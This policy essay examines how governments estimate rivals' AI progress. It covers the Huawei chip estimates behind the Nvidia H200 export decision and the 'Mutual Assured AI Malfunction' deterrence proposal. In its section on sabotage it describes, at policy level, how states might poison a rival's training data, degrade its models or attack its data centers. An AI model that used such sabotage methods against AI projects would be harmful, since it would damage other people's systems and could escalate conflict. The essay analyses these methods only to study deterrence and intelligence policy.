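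Whether the dialogue met in November is unconfirmed. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had set it for 27 November. The newspaper counted a September session led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng as the first round. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri wrote in a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next round was still due that month. There is no public sign that either side has raised verification.

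Of the three possible agreements, incident reporting has the best prospects. At a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December, the Chinese AI adviser Gao Wen argued against unnecessary restrictions on the industry. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, also opposed letting powerful figures with vested interests set the pace of development, but he suggested mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Trump has promised to oppose any international regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. A compute cap or a research ban would need far more verification, and neither government has publicly proposed either in these talks.

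## How estimates of a rival's AI change policy

With no agreement in force, governments act on their own estimates of how advanced a rival's AI is. These estimates affect what they build, what they let companies sell and whether they think talks are worthwhile. Under one proposal, an estimate could lead one state to attack another's data centers.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Overestimating a rival wastes money and can start a needless race. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson said satellites had shown that American guesses about Soviet missiles were far too high: "We were building things we didn't need to build." A race can also outlast the fear that started it. American and British scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they thought Germany might get one first. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind, but work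 at Los Alamos continued.

Underestimating a rival leads to complacency, as many people discovered when DeepSeek released R1. A government that thinks it is far ahead may also miss the chance to negotiate, because it sees little to gain from a deal. Overestimating a rival's ability to cheat also hinders agreement. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests. Washington wanted seven inspections a year because American officials doubted they could otherwise tell small underground tests from earthquakes, but Moscow offered only three. The two sides settled for a treaty that allowed underground tests, which continued for almost three decades.

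Officials can draw different policy conclusions from the same correct estimate. If Huawei makes a lot of AI chips, one official may conclude that export controls have failed and Nvidia should compete for Chinese customers, while another may conclude that China needs to be cut off from more chipmaking machines.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Supporters argued that Huawei was already a strong competitor, so keeping Nvidia out would only help Huawei grow. Opponents argued that Huawei was weak, so the sales would give China computing power it could not get otherwise. Both arguments depended on how many chips Huawei could make and how good they were.

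The US government's first public estimate of Huawei's AI chip output was low. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. According to Xataka's *EEUU asegura que Huawei no podrá fabricar más de 200.000 chips*, he also warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly. The same month David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said China was at most two years behind in chip design. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that if America stayed out of China, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered".

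The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026) describes a report with much higher numbers that Nvidia gave the administration. In it, Nvidia forecast that Huawei would sell a million AI chips in 2025 and claimed that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia did no new modeling and took its estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis, several Wall Street firms and a think tank. It did not mention how much weaker Huawei's chips were.

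The account of what officials relied on comes mainly from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) reports that Trump saw a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. Officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, although recent reports had put its plan at 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

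Four days after the announcement, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), disputed both findings in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He accepted that CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72, but attributed this to its using more than five times as many chips. Comparing single systems is fair for a customer who is choosing one and has cheap electricity, but misleading when assessing a country, because each CloudMatrix uses 384 chips from a limited supply. McGuire calculated that even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable ones.

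McGuire also estimated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 was about 30% more powerful than the 910C, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027.

### What later production showed

Epoch AI later estimated the 2025 total at about 800,000 chips, four times Kessler's number and twice McGuire's main estimate. Of the three earlier figures, Nvidia's forecast of a million was the closest to Epoch AI's, even though Nvidia had the most to gain from a high forecast.

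But Nvidia's conclusion did not follow from its numbers. Huawei made 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in early 2026, or about 3% after adjusting for its chips' lower performance, according to Epoch AI figures cited by The Wire China. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

The White House forecast looks the least accurate. If "a few million" meant three million, the forecast was seven times the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects for 2026, and twice Huawei's expected output of all AI chips. DIGITIMES (2026) forecast in April that all Chinese companies combined would ship only 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026.

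McGuire underestimated Huawei's chip production but was right that its share of computing power would stay small. He had tested his argument against twice the production he expected, and it still held. Officials who compared single systems could not have run the same test, because their comparison did not depend on how many chips Huawei made.

### The estimate both sides lacked

Neither side predicted what Beijing would do. Sacks had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, but by the following weekend he was saying "They're rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). McGuire had said China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

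Opponents of chip sales to China had feared that Chinese companies would get millions of chips. The administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Yet ARY News' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported in mid-May that Nvidia had not delivered any H200s. Several large internet companies later obtained about 10,000 each, while the far larger stock in Hong Kong awaited Beijing's approval, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

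Pride may be part of the explanation. Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. Senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) suggests that some in Beijing may instead want to force laboratories to use Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwells. Telling these motives apart would have required sources close to the officials who decide, rather than better factory estimates.

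It is also unclear how much the estimates influenced Trump. He had recently met Xi, and Huang had lobbied him for months. In January, Kessler defended the new rule by telling Reuters that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in Financial Express. That reason does not depend on Huawei's output. Officials may have used the estimate to justify a decision they already favored.

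### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A wrong estimate would be far more dangerous under a proposal from March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage would keep every state from trying.

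Sabotage would begin covertly, with insiders or hackers spoiling training data or degrading a model. If that failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. The three think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They worry most about AI systems that do AI research without people, since these might compress many years of progress into one.

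The threat works only if intelligence agencies can do three things:

- See the project. They would probably find a giant campus but could miss a smaller or disguised site.
- Judge its progress. For an unreleased model, this would take test results, stolen files or an insider.
- Know when the project crosses the line. AI systems take over research gradually, and a laboratory might not know itself which month its project became a bid for dominance.

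A state that was unsure would have to decide how much evidence justified an attack. If the attack would certainly work, a calculating government strikes when:

- Chance that the rival has crossed the line > cost of attacking ÷ loss the attack would prevent

The more a government fears losing to a dominant rival, the weaker the evidence on which it would attack. If it thinks losing would be ten times as bad as the consequences of an attack, it should attack whenever it puts the probability of losing above 10%. An unexplained building and a few researchers who have stopped publishing could plausibly justify an estimate of 16%, even though that evidence would be far too weak for a public accusation.

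Political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in his critique, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that agencies that watch chips and data centers may miss an advance in algorithms or see a threat where none exists. Hendrycks and his co-authors think secrets would be hard to keep, because leading projects need huge facilities and many staff whom spies can recruit or hack. This argument is fairly strong for the biggest projects. They also suggest letting AI systems inspect a rival's work and confirm, without revealing its code, that it keeps to agreed limits. These inspections would help most with judging a rival's progress, but they require cooperation that rivals currently lack.

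Other critics think the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under this proposal a state would strike first, against AI its rival is still developing. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned that this could make war more likely. The proposal tries to address the risk by having states agree on the steps of escalation in advance, build data centers away from cities, and start with sabotage that does limited damage. These measures would reduce the deaths from a mistaken attack without making one less likely.

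Sabotage may only delay a project and give its owner a reason to hide the next one. A state could attack again, but each attack might reveal how the state gained access. Proponents of deterrence by sabotage also argue that states can already sabotage each other's AI projects, so a government that races for dominance invites attack whether or not anyone adopts their plan. That is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that deterrence would be stable, because stability depends on intelligence that no agency has publicly shown it can provide.

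### Does intelligence calm a rivalry?

Johnson's remark supports the view that leaders who can count a rival's weapons no longer have to plan for the largest number they can imagine. An American estimate published in December 2007 had a similar effect. It judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and George W. Bush later wrote that it had tied his hands on military action.

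The opposite view is that secret assessments feed rivalry because few people can challenge them and officials can leak the alarming parts. In late 1957, newspapers reported that the secret Gaither report portrayed America as gravely vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Readers could not see how little evidence there was for the predicted missile gap.

Collecting intelligence can also alarm a rival. A hacker who can read a laboratory's training logs may be able to corrupt its training too. A Chinese official who found an American hacker in a laboratory's systems could not tell whether the hacker meant to measure the model or sabotage it, and the sabotage proposal would give the official more reason to assume sabotage.

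Intelligence on AI can probably calm fears about things analysts can count or test, such as Huawei's output and released models. It will do less to calm fears about a suspected secret model, because failing to find one rarely proves that it doesn't exist.

### Pressure from officials and companies

Nvidia wanted to sell chips, and it chose which outside estimates the government saw. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist, told The Wire China that the company had "really damaged their credibility on Capitol Hill". But Allen supports the controls, and McGuire helped design them while in government. Most experts on this subject have a position to defend, so their methods deserve more weight than their affiliations.

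Officials can put more direct pressure on analysts. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a gang that Trump had linked to it. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the president. Gabbard later dismissed the council's acting chairman and his deputy, and her office said she was ending politicization. The same council would draft a joint assessment of Chinese AI, and its analysts know about the request and the dismissals.

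Sometimes leaders just reach a decision before the agencies have argued out their differences. In mid-November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Business Standard's *US officials divided over Chinese spying claims after Jensen Huang's return*, a Reuters report, describes how officials drew different conclusions from the same intelligence about her:

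- The FBI judged that it did not show she was an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence.
- The CIA found no clear sign that she had held or passed on sensitive information, but left open the possibility of new evidence.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio had indicated in a classified memo that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her.

The National Security Council held no cabinet-level meeting on the matter, and the agencies did not share the reports with Congress. Trump consulted the vice president, the attorney general and Jay Clayton, but not Rubio. He then called for Huang's return, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. Citing the attorney general, Trump said that officials knew of nothing illegal Huang had done and that his return did not endanger the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

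Trump may have been right about that, and nobody has reported that he told the FBI or the CIA what to conclude. But according to Head Topics, he and Vice President JD Vance also valued Huang as a protector of American open-weight models. That gave them a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation. In a formal debate, they would have had to hear the other interpretation too.

### The case for publishing assessments

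Publishing estimates lets outsiders find mistakes in them. Kessler gave Congress one number without a breakdown, and Moolenaar had to ask for a briefing on the evidence behind the H200 decision. If officials had published "a few million" with a range and a method, specialists could have pointed out within days that Huawei lacked the memory to make that many 910Cs.

Agencies have good reasons to be cautious about publishing detailed assessments. Doing so can expose a source or show a rival what to hide, as when Chinese authorities restricted databases that American researchers had used. Publishing also makes an assessment more useful to politicians, who are then more tempted to influence what it says. Starting in 1981, the Pentagon issued *Soviet Military Power*, an illustrated booklet that critics said exaggerated the threat. The Soviet government responded with its own booklet about American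 forces.

How much an agency can safely publish depends on the subject. Much of the evidence on Chinese chip production comes from teardowns, company filings and trade data, so an agency could publish its range and assumptions every year, then compare them with later evidence, while revealing little about its sources. An assessment of an unreleased model might depend on one person inside the laboratory. The agencies could still give the full version of that assessment to the congressional intelligence committees, which did not receive the reports on Alice Huang.
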